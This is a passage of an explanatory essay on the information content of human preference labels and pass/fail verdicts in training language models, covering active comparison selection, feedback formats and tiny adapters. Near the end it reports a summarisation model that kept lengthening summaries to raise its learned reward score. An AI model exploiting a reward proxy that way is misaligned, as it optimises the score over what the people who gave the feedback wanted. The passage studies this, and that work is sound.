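The rule that Zhou and Biyik describe as the most common for neural networks ignores this distinction. Under this rule, researchers train several reward models and ask about the pair whose winner the models disagree on most. If half of the models put the chance of A winning at 51 per cent and the other half at 49, they disagree as much as possible about the winner, but the answer would provide only about 0.0003 bits of information on average (own calculation).

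### Sixteen answers, 120 pairs

In March 2026, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied the idea to a language model in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They started from a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma that already followed instructions but had not yet learned from preferences. They used 200,000 training prompts on subjects from coding to reading comprehension, and a judge chose between two answers to each. They kept another 1,000 prompts for tuning and 1,000 for the final test, where they measured the win rate, the average probability that the judge prefers the trained model's answer to the starting model's. A win rate of 50 per cent means no improvement.

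They compared four training procedures:

- Offline RLHF collects all the choices on answers from the starting model, then fits a reward model, then trains the language model with it.
- Periodic RLHF pauses after every 25,600 choices, retrains both models on everything collected so far, and collects the next choices on answers from the new language model.
- Online RLHF adjusts both models slightly after every 64 choices.
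- Information-directed exploration works like online RLHF but also chooses which two answers the judge compares.

In the last two procedures, the language model writes sixteen answers to each prompt, which form 120 pairs. Online RLHF picks one pair at random. The exploration procedure chooses more carefully, which requires a range of plausible reward functions, but an ordinary reward model supplies only one.

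It gets this range from 100 variants of the reward model's last layers, which turn the model's internal representation of an answer into a score. Each variant adds the outputs of two small networks to the main score. One network has fixed random weights, and the other learns from the judge's choices. On answers like those the judge has already compared, the learning network can compensate for the random one, so the variants' scores converge. On unfamiliar answers, the random networks still make the scores differ. The team calls the result an epistemic neural network. The extra networks add well under 5 per cent to the number of parameters.

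For each of the 120 pairs, the procedure uses the Bradley-Terry formula to calculate the probability, under each variant, that the first answer wins. It then computes the variance of the 100 probabilities for each pair and sends the judge the pair with the highest variance. In the tenant's example, the variances would be 0.001 for polite against rude, 0.16 for short against long and zero for the near copies, which ranks the pairs in the same order as their expected gains.

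However, variance only approximates information gain. If half of the variants predict a probability of 0.4 and half predict 0.6, the variance is 0.01 and the expected gain is 0.03 bits. If half predict 0.8 and half predict 1, the variance is still 0.01, but the expected gain is 0.11 bits (own calculations). The rule therefore undervalues questions whose answer is likely but not certain.

Asghari and colleagues give examples of the pairs that the rule ranks highest and lowest before any training. For a prompt about whether a comment on water-rich foods is positive or negative, the lowest-ranked pair is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", so a choice between them could only be about wording. The highest-ranked pair is "positive" and "Neutral.", so the choice shows which reading of the comment the judge accepts.

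### What produced the tenfold gain

Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 choices to reach the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. Earlier work on choosing comparisons for language models had reported gains of two to five times, according to the paper's literature review.

The choice of questions accounts for only part of the difference. The exploration procedure also always asks about answers from the current language model and updates both the language model and the reward model continually. It trains the language model on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the sixteen answers, while the offline procedure uses random pairs. The comparison with online RLHF best isolates the choice of questions, although the two online procedures use different last layers in the reward model. The team found that the larger layers did not improve the other procedures. The paper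 shows the four win rates only as curves, without numbers for each feature. According to The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, an independent review, the curves show that online and periodic RLHF help but don't close the gap.

In online training, the language model learns from a signal equal to the reward model's predicted probability that an answer beats its rival, minus one half. Answers with a better than even chance of winning therefore become more likely, and the others less likely. In earlier online methods, the win rate collapsed after a number of batches. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every signal. Going back to an earlier version of the model or training in smaller steps also dealt with the collapse, but gave a lower win rate than the nudge. The researchers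 also tried updating the language model directly from the choices, without a reward model. This did somewhat better than offline RLHF but clearly worse than online RLHF with a reward model.

A choice between two answers carries at most one bit, so at most 20,000 bits of labels were enough to match the performance that the offline run reached with 200,000 labels. Most of the offline labels therefore added little to that performance. Both runs asked for one pairwise choice per prompt, so the gain came from which answers the judge compared and how the learner used the choices. The offline judge saw only answers from the starting model, and a choice between two poor letters does little to show which of two good letters is better.

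The offline labels may still have held more than 20,000 bits of information, because a better training method might have got more out of them. The 20,000 choices conveyed less than a full bit each, because the judge's answers were partly random. If the judge favoured the better answer three times in four, each choice conveyed at most 0.19 bits about which answer was better, or about 3,800 bits in total (own calculation).

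### A judge that follows the formula

A reward model, not people, made these choices. It was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google language model, and had been trained on real human feedback. It scored both answers, turned the scores into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, and drew the choice at random with that probability. Asghari and colleagues argue that using a reward model more complex than the model being trained makes the results more likely to carry over to people.

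The simulation still makes the learner's task easier, because the learner assumes the Bradley-Terry formula and here that assumption is exactly true. The judge's errors have no consistent direction and become rarer as the gap between the answers grows. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that people's inconsistencies in two datasets of human judgements leaned in particular directions. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6 per cent of cases. A learner that seeks out the questions on which its reward functions disagree may end up asking about such contested matters, where answers depend most on wording and mood.

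The same simulated judge also graded the final models, so any quirk in its preferences counts as quality. A procedure that learns those preferences faster also learns the quirks faster.

The paper's best-known figure, a 1,000-fold gain at one million labels, is a projection. Asghari and colleagues fitted each procedure's win rate w after n choices with a curve of the form

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)⁻ᵇ

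where a and b are constants. The larger b is, the faster the win rate approaches 100 per cent. For the gain to grow from 10 at 20,000 choices to 1,000 at one million, b has to be about 2.2 times as large for exploration as for offline RLHF. If the true ratio were 1.5, the gain would be about 70 (own calculations). The projection also requires the offline curve to hold up to a billion labels, 5,000 times as many as the experiment had prompts. If offline training levelled off before then, no number of offline labels would match the other procedure and the ratio would lose its meaning.

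### Where random questions do as well

No one appears to have replicated the DeepMind experiment with human judges. The closest tests on other language models also used AI judges, and their results differ on how much choosing which comparisons to ask for helps.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no clear advantage in choosing which pairs to compare over picking them at random. The researchers trained four language models of up to 7 billion parameters online, using direct preference optimisation. Their selection method first took the prompts on which the model's answers were least predictable, then the pairs of answers with the largest gap between the scores implied by the model itself. Models trained this way won about as often as models trained on random pairs, and sometimes less often, although selection made each cycle of asking and updating take about twenty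 times as long.

This conflicts with the DeepMind result less directly than it seems to. The second step of the selection method favors pairs where the learner already estimates a large gap between the two answers. The learner can usually predict the choice in those pairs, so this step comes close to reversing expected information gain. The experiment also trained without a separate reward model, an approach that performed worse in the DeepMind tests. Oh and colleagues suggest that fresh answers from the current model are already so informative that random pairs are hard to improve on. This is consistent with the DeepMind finding that part of the gain came from online training alone.

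Choosing pairs did have one benefit in their tests. On a harmlessness task, a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters lost an average of 9.6 points on standard benchmarks when trained on random pairs and none when trained on chosen pairs. The standard deviation across the random-pair runs was 15.9 points, so a few failed runs probably caused most of the loss.

Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, report a clearer gain from choosing which comparisons to ask for, but at a much smaller scale. Their model had 70 million parameters, and another reward model replaced the human judge. Bayesian inference keeps a probability for every plausible reward function and updates these probabilities with each answer. This takes too much computation for a whole neural network, so they did it only for the last layer,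 which has about 512 weights, and approximated the probabilities by a bell curve around the best estimate.

To choose a pair, the method draws a reward function from the bell curve and takes the answer it scores highest. The second answer can be another strong one, the one whose chance of losing to the first is most uncertain, or one that balances strength and uncertainty. With 1,400 preferences, the best of five such settings correctly predicted 59.7 per cent of unseen choices, against 56.1 per cent for random pairs, averaged over three runs. With 3,500 preferences, the figures were 63.5 and 54.9 per cent, from a single run.

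All the settings beat random pairs, but the evidence is weak. The first test used only 500 prompts, which gives each accuracy a standard error of about two percentage points (own calculation). The random-pair model did worse with 3,500 preferences than with 1,400, which suggests that results varied considerably between runs. In the larger test, the setting that always chose a strong rival did best, while the one that chose only by uncertainty reached 58.7 per cent.

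Asking about the most uncertain pair may therefore not be the best use of a question. Information that distinguishes two bad letters is of little use for learning to write good ones. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), which describes an earlier experiment by some of the same DeepMind researchers, reports the best results from double Thompson sampling. This method draws a plausible reward function at random and takes the answer it scores highest, then draws again for the second answer, so each answer in the pair could be the best. The 2026 procedure avoids most comparisons between bad answers in another way, by taking its sixteen candidates from a language model that is itself improving.

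### Choosing the format as well as the question

Expected information gain is measured in bits whatever the question, so a learner can also use it to choose between kinds of feedback. For this it needs a model of how a person gives each kind. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose one for robots that learn from people. They treat every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options, in which a person picks option c with a probability proportional to

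exp( β × r(ψ(c)) )

Here r is the reward function, and ψ maps the option to behaviour that r can score. The constant β measures how reliably the person picks options with high reward. At β = 0 she picks at random, and she makes fewer mistakes as β increases. For a pick among several drafts, this is the Plackett-Luce model.

Often nobody lists the options. If the tenant writes her own letter, she chooses from all the letters she could have written. If she stops the AI system halfway through a draft, she chooses stopping over letting it finish, which is evidence that she would rather have no letter than the one it was writing. If she tells the system not to threaten the landlord, she chooses from all the instructions she could have given, and ψ maps her instruction to the set of letters without a threat.

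With such a model for each format, the learner can calculate each format's expected gain and ask for the one with the highest. Jeon and colleagues note that some formats require more than others, for instance more human time. They say this would be straightforward to add to the formula, but they do not add it. One way is to divide the expected gain by the time an answer takes.

In the tenant's example, comparing a short letter with a long one has an expected gain of 0.53 bits. Suppose a letter she wrote herself would let the learner identify the right one of the four reward functions nine times in ten, with errors spread evenly over the other three. That letter would convey 1.37 bits. If the comparison takes her one minute and the letter fifteen, the letter gives more than twice as much information per answer, but the comparison gives almost six times as much per minute (own calculations;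 the times are assumptions). The letter would still be the better request if the system's drafts all had the same length and tone, because comparing them could not distinguish between the reward functions.

Jeon and colleagues tested the choice of format in simulation. A robot had to find routes across grids of 25 by 25 squares, and the reward depended on the colours of the squares. The learner could ask for a demonstration of the best route between two points or for a comparison of two routes. The simulated person never erred, so after each answer the learner could discard every reward function that contradicted it. At each step, the learner asked the question it expected to leave the fewest reward functions. They averaged the results over fifty true reward functions, with ten questions each.

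Asking for demonstrations worked better at the start, when the learner knew little, and asking for comparisons worked better later. A learner that could use both ended with more accurate reward functions than one that had only demonstrations, and it needed fewer questions than one that had only comparisons. A comparison that splits the remaining reward functions evenly rules out half of them, which is one bit of information. A demonstrated route rules out every reward function under which some other route would have been better, which can be far more than half. Once all the remaining reward functions give the same best routes, further demonstrations add nothing, but a comparison between two inferior routes may still rule some functions out. The experiment did not account for errors or the effort of answering, and a person may find a full demonstration much harder to give than a comparison.

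*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons narrow down the reward function strictly more than demonstrations or corrections do. Comparisons can relate any two behaviours, whereas a demonstration relates the best behaviour only to others with the same starting point. The proof covers the case where every possible answer in each format has been given, so it does not conflict with the grid experiment, which asked only ten questions.

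*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compares six kinds of feedback on ten simulated control tasks: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons of descriptions. A description gives a score to a whole group of similar situations. The two kinds of description generally produced the best results, although demonstrations did best on a swimming task. Each dataset held about 10,000 items, but a person would need far longer to make 10,000 corrections than 10,000 comparisons. The simulated descriptions also contained the exact average reward of each group, which no person could supply, so their lead probably overstates how much information people's descriptions would convey.

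Jeon and colleagues add that a person's choice of feedback format can also be informative. If the tenant can rank the four drafts, correct one or delete them all, and she deletes them, the learner can infer that she thought none was worth correcting. A choice among three formats can carry up to 1.6 bits, in addition to what the feedback conveys.

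## One bit per attempt: how much a few bits can change a trained model

AI developers now train language models on millions of right-or-wrong verdicts, because a program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, or run tests on code, without a human judge. One attempt may run to thousands of words, but John Schulman and his colleagues at Thinking Machines argue in *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025) that a model learns roughly one bit from it.

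They used the argument to explain why a very small adapter was enough in their experiments. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the weights of a language model (the numbers that determine its behaviour) as they are and trains an addition to each large weight matrix W:

W′ = W + γBA

Here γ is a constant, and B and A are two thin matrices whose shared dimension is the rank. At rank 1, B is a single column and A is a single row. Adapting a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, which has about 16.8 million numbers, then requires training only 8,192 numbers (own calculation).

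Schulman and his colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (school word problems) and the harder MATH, scoring each answer only as correct or incorrect. With the best learning rate for each version, an adapter of rank 1 reached the same peak accuracy as training all the weights, within the noise of the results. A larger run with a Qwen model and harder problems gave almost identical learning curves for adapters of different sizes and for full training. In supervised training, where a model learns to predict every token of example texts, the small adapters fell behind once the dataset exceeded their capacity.

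The MATH run made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems. At one bit per attempt, the verdicts carried at most 320,000 bits. The rank-1 adapter had about 3 million parameters, and earlier research had found that neural networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, so the adapter could store nearly twenty times as much information as the verdicts could supply. Example texts supply roughly one bit per token, so two or three novels would have supplied as many bits as the whole run (own calculations).

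The experiment is consistent with this estimate but doesn't test it, because a small adapter would also be enough if the model needed only a small change, however many bits the verdicts supplied.

### Why a long gradient carries no more than the score

An obvious objection is that the model gets far more than a bit from each attempt. The update to its weights contains millions of numbers, and their values depend on every token the model wrote. In the training method that Thinking Machines analysed, known as policy gradient, the update is

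G = S × Adv

S is the gradient of the attempt's log-probability, which gives the direction to move each weight to make the model more likely to write that attempt again. Adv, the advantage, is the score minus a baseline.

The training program can calculate S once the attempt is finished, before anything checks the answer. With a fixed baseline, it can also calculate both possible updates, one for "right" and one for "wrong". The verdict only decides which update the program applies, so it carries at most one bit, even if each update is 3 million numbers long.

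The proof puts this in terms of mutual information. Let R be the unknown reward function and let the history be everything that happened earlier in training. Then

I(G; R | history) ≤ I((S, Adv); R | history) = I(Adv; R | S, history) ≤ H(Adv)

The first step follows from the data-processing inequality, because G is computed from S and Adv. The second holds because S adds no information about R. The model's attempt depends on R only through earlier verdicts, which the history already includes. The last step holds because a signal can't carry more information than its entropy, which is at most log₂ B bits for an advantage with B possible values, or one bit for two values. If the baseline is the average score of K attempts at the same problem, the argument applies to the whole group, whose K verdicts carry at most K bits. These limits add up across groups, so N attempts carry at most N bits.

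The second step can fail if a programming agent runs the tests itself before handing in its code, because the attempt then already contains information about the reward. Other kinds of reinforcement learning can also get more information from each attempt. A model that learns to predict how its surroundings respond gets information from every observation, and Thinking Machines note that the limit may apply only to policy gradient methods. The limit is also only a maximum, since a model that never succeeds gets the same reward every time and learns nothing.

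### Several attempts at one problem

When a problem has one correct answer, 32 attempts supply much less than 32 bits. Suppose the attempts end in M distinct answers. Either one of these is correct or none is, so the verdicts can form only M + 1 patterns and carry at most

log₂(M + 1) bits

An attempt that repeats an earlier answer gets the same verdict and adds no information. The verdicts are therefore equivalent to a pick among M options, with "none of these" as an extra choice.

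| Distinct answers (M) | Pick among M, bits | Pick with "none of these", bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 32 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The extra choice adds little to the ceiling for large sets, but it shows, as ratings do, when none of the options is good.

If each MATH problem has one correct answer, the ceiling for the whole run falls from 320,000 bits to about 50,000, even if no two attempts at a problem agree. In practice a model repeats answers, which reduces the information further. Suppose 32 attempts at a problem produce three different answers, to which the learner assigns a 70, 10 and 5 per cent chance of being correct. The verdicts then convey 1.3 bits on average. Blind guessing yields even less. Answers in the American competition AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and the verdicts on 32 different random guesses at one of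 them convey 0.36 bits on average (own calculations).

This limit doesn't apply to tasks with many acceptable answers. Thirty-two programs or 32 letters to a landlord can each be good or bad, so the verdicts on them could carry up to 32 bits.

### Bits per unit of computation

The philosopher Toby Ord drew a pessimistic conclusion from the same count in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). He compared reinforcement learning with pretraining, in which a language model first learns to predict the next token in trillions of tokens of text. Naming one token out of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. As the model improves, it can predict more of each token from the context, and Ord estimates that for most of pretraining about 3 bits per token remain to be learned.

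In reinforcement learning, the model has to write a whole attempt before it is graded. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from 2025, used about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem in its first version and 23,000 in the next. At one bit per attempt, that is less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. For longer tasks, such as software work that takes a person an hour and a half, Ord guessed a million tokens per attempt, and expected the problem to grow as developers trained models on longer tasks. By these figures, pretraining provides between 30,000 and 3 million times as many bits per token (own calculation).

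Ord supports the figure of 3 bits with a check on GPT-4. He puts its size at about a trillion parameters, or 30 trillion bits, and its training text at 10 trillion tokens, which leaves 3 bits of storage per token. This counts every bit used to store a parameter. At the 2 bits per parameter that Thinking Machines cite, GPT-4 could have stored only 0.2 bits per token, which would shrink the advantage of pretraining by a factor of fifteen (own calculation). The advantage would still be at least in the thousands.

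A pass/fail verdict carries at most one bit on average, and carries that much only if the model succeeds half of the time. Critics of the one-bit argument point out that a success with probability a carries log₂(1/a) bits, which is far more than one bit when a is small. The two claims are consistent because such successes are rare and each failure then carries little information, so the average stays below one bit (own calculations).

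| Chance of success (a) | Bits from a success | Bits from a failure | Average per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.0014 | 0.011 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 0.0000014 | 0.000021 |

A model that succeeds once in a million attempts learns almost 20 bits from that success but has to write about a million attempts to get it. Giving the model a correct solution avoids this search. The solution conveys log₂(1/a) bits about what counts as correct, where a is the model's success rate, however long the text is. For a model that already succeeds one time in four, a worked example with thousands of tokens conveys only 2 bits about which attempts are right. Most of the other information in the example concerns its author's wording. Counting every token as useful therefore exaggerates the advantage of supervised training for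 a model that is already good at the task.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove a related result for a simplified language model. If the starting model gives the right response a likelihood of α, raising this to 1 − ε takes a number of scored attempts that grows, up to logarithmic factors, like

(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

where γ measures how clearly the right response stands out from the others. For a target of 99 per cent, lowering α from one in ten to one in a thousand takes about ten times as many attempts (own calculation). Developers avoid much of this cost by first training the model on examples close to the target task, so that some of its attempts succeed when reinforcement learning begins.

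Denser rewards also raise the limit. If a checker marks each of T steps as right or wrong, an attempt can convey up to T bits. A partial-credit score with 32 binary digits could carry 32 bits in theory, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. These figures are also upper limits. A checker that marks a thousand steps of a proof conveys little if the model could already reliably predict that 990 of them were sound.

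### Which bits matter

Reinforcement learning gets so few bits per attempt that its large gains in mathematics and programming need an explanation. Practitioners report visible improvement after as few as ten training steps. Training a model on every token of its own successful attempts supplies far more bits but reportedly works less well.

Ord's explanation is that reinforcement learning gives depth in a few areas without breadth. DeepMind's game-playing programs reached superhuman strength in single games, but what they learned in one game usually interfered with learning another. Pretraining covered every subject people write about, so progress on one test came with progress on many others. Ord expected this broad progress to weaken as developers relied more on reinforcement learning, with large gains on the tasks they train for and fewer unplanned new abilities.

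Another possible explanation is that a few bits can change a model a lot when they all concern the goal. Suppose an AI system learns from a letter that got a heater repaired. Most of the bits it gets from predicting the words concern the sender's address, the make of the heater and turns of phrase. Only one bit records whether the letter worked, but it is the one the tenant cares about. On this view, ordinary text also contains the useful bits, but mixed with many more irrelevant ones. A few bits aimed entirely at the goal can then do more than many mostly irrelevant ones, provided the model is already close to the goal. This would also explain why models trained this way have uneven abilities, since the verdicts push only towards the tasks that developers chose to score. The explanation is a conjecture, and Ord allows that bits differ in value, as knowing whether a task succeeded is more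 useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

The two explanations are compatible, and both are consistent with the count of bits, but they imply different levels of concern about it. If only a few bits matter, the low rate per token makes training use more computation but doesn't limit how good a model becomes at a chosen task. The range of tasks the model does well would then depend on how many tasks the developers score.

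### Thirteen parameters

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) tests how small a useful change to a trained model can be. Its method, TinyLoRA, finds the main directions in which each weight matrix already acts and freezes them. It then trains a short list of numbers, which fixed random matrices turn into a new mixture of those directions. All the weight matrices can share the same list, so the method works even with one trained number.

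They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model that already followed instructions, on the 7,500 problems of GSM8K. One version learned from verdicts on its own attempts, and the other from worked solutions.

| Trained parameters | Accuracy after learning from verdicts | Accuracy after learning from worked solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

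Supervised training worked best with at least a million parameters. Morris and colleagues suggest that a worked solution doesn't show which of its features matter, so the model has to store them all, whereas verdicts separate the features that lead to a right answer from those that don't. This supports the view that the relevance of the bits matters more than their number, at least when there is little room to store them.

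The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, as much as 26 letters of plain text. They allow at most 2 to the power 208 different adapters, so whatever the model learned from the problems fits in 208 bits. Each problem got twelve attempts, four in each of three rounds. If a problem has one correct answer, the verdicts on those attempts can carry up to log₂ 13 = 3.7 bits, or about 28,000 bits for all the problems. The adapter holds less than 1 per cent of that (own calculations). Much of what the verdicts conveyed must have been either answers to particular problems or repetitions of the same general lesson, just as a thousand tenants who all prefer the shorter letter repeat a single bit.

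In a second experiment, Morris and colleagues trained the same model on the harder MATH problems and found a smaller gain on GSM8K. The model scored 88 per cent before any training, and training 13 parameters raised this to 92. The starting scores in the two experiments probably differ because the prompts or the test procedure did, so some of the 15-point gain in the first may have come from adapting to the form of the test. The effect was clearer on harder problems. Averaged over six benchmarks, accuracy rose from 40 per cent to 50 with 13 parameters trained, 53 with 196 and 55 with all 7.6 billion.

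The results also depend on the starting model. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and training fewer than five parameters barely helped Llama. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. They tested only mathematics. They suggest that the model may already have had the knowledge and only needed to change its style, for instance by writing longer answers, which are known to help with such problems.

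*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measures the size of such changes more generally. It defines the complexity of a task for a given model as the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score using that model. The program may contain training examples, an adapter or a prompt, so the measure puts all three on one scale. Nobody can calculate the true minimum, but any program that works gives an upper limit on it. For models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, programs of 151 kilobytes or less were enough for strong performance on some of the three tasks tested, which were mathematics, translation and following instructions.

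Models fresh from pretraining could reach strong performance, but often only with programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After the developers' further training, far shorter programs reached the same level. TinyLoRA's 26 bytes were added to a model whose developers had already done most of that work.

### From the labels to the language model

In RLHF, the scores come from a reward model that learned from people. It can score any number of outputs at no cost in human time, and each score is a number with many possible values, so it may seem that the language model gets a steady supply of information about what people want. The scores do supply new information, but it is about the reward model. The people contributed only their labels. If developers collect no further labels during training and nothing else reflects the people's opinions, the limit is

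I(opinions; trained model) ≤ I(opinions; pretraining) + I(opinions; labels | pretraining)

The first term is the information about the opinions that the pretrained models already contained, since their training text includes many complaints, reviews and compliments. The second is the information the labels added. No term grows with the number of attempts.

The preference labels in HelpSteer2, for example, carry at most 18,000 bits. Suppose a language model writes a million answers and learns one bit from each score given by a reward model that Nvidia trained on those labels. It would learn a million bits about how the reward model scores, of which at most 18,000 could come from the annotators (own calculation; the million answers are an assumption). The rest reflect the reward model's pretraining and accidents of its training, including its mistakes. With more attempts, the language model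 can follow the reward model more closely, but it can't learn from them where the reward model and the annotators disagree.

For mathematics problems, the answer key takes the place of the labels. The key to one AIME problem holds at most 10 bits, so a model can't learn more than that about the answer, however many times it tries the problem.

In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, in which a person watched two short clips and chose the one closer to a backflip. The person spent less than an hour on this, about four seconds per comparison. Meanwhile, the robot practised for about 70 hours of simulated time, guided by a reward function that the program fitted to the person's choices and updated as new ones arrived. Nearly all the robot's feedback came from that function, but everything it learned about what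 the person wanted came from the comparisons, which carried at most one bit each, or about 900 bits in total.

The robot had no pretraining and began by moving at random, so 900 bits can't have contained the whole skill. It learned from practice how its body moved and what happened when it jumped, and the comparisons supplied only the goal. The limit on labels applies to information about people's preferences, not to the skill a learner can build up from other sources, mainly pretraining in the case of a language model.

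### How a few bits change every answer

A bit that a model has learned affects everything it writes afterwards. Suppose the tenant's AI system writes in eight styles, each equally often, and she wants one of them. Identifying that style takes 3 bits. If training then makes the system write only in that style, each new letter reflects 3 bits of selection compared with the original mix, and a thousand letters reflect 3,000 bits. The system has learned nothing more about her, because it applies the same 3 bits to every letter.

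*Measuring Optimization Power* defines the amount of selection in a similar way, as the base-two logarithm of 1/P, where P is the chance that a random draw would do at least as well. By this measure, raising a model's success rate from one in a thousand to nearly 100% amounts to about 10 bits on every problem, though the lesson behind the improvement might be as short as "check each step". Similarly, a 50-bit password can open a file of any size without containing the file's contents.

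The small number of bits is enough because pretraining has already supplied the behaviours, and further training only has to make some of them more common. In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), labellers trained a 774-million-parameter model to write cheerful continuations by making 5,000 picks, each from four samples. Those picks conveyed only about 1,600 bits at the rate estimated from the labellers' agreement (own calculation). They only had to show that the labellers wanted cheerful text, because pretraining had already taught GPT-2 English and what cheerful text looks like.

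The same amount of feedback would do little for a behaviour the model lacks. Matching 5,000 Latin words to their 5,000 English meanings takes about 54,000 bits, so 1,600 bits couldn't teach the vocabulary, let alone the grammar. Verdicts on guesses would also supply those bits very slowly, since the verdict on a random guess at one word's meaning carries about 0.003 bits (own calculations).

A few bits can also change a model more than people intended. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human judgements wrote better summaries than a 12-billion-parameter model with only supervised training. But the labellers tended to prefer longer summaries. One bit can record which of two lengths people prefer, but not how long is too long, so reinforcement learning kept lengthening the summaries while that raised the score, until they reached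 the length limit.
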